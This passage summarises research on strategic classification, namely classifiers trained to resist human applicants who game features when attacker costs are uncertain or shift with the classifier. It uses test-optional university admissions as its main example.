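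Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose training a classifier to minimise its worst error over a range of plausible attacker costs. The range should include the true costs but be no wider than necessary, because a wider range weakens their guarantees.

### Prices that respond to the classifier

Even a correct price list may become wrong once the defender starts using it. Sommer, Hikri and colleagues argue in *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025) that a classifier creates demand for the features it rewards, and that this demand determines their prices. Their training method calculates those prices.

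Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, add a delay and uncertainty about the effect. Their main example is university admissions. When colleges made standardised tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand for test preparation and its price fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

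In Alhanouti and colleagues' model, the decision-maker knows this year's prices but only a range for next year's, and that range depends on the classifier chosen now. They tested it on synthetic data and on data based partly on real admissions statistics. Their classifier did somewhat worse in the first year than one that ignored its effect on prices, but better over the two years together. Some of the improvement came from pushing next year's prices in a direction that made manipulation harder.
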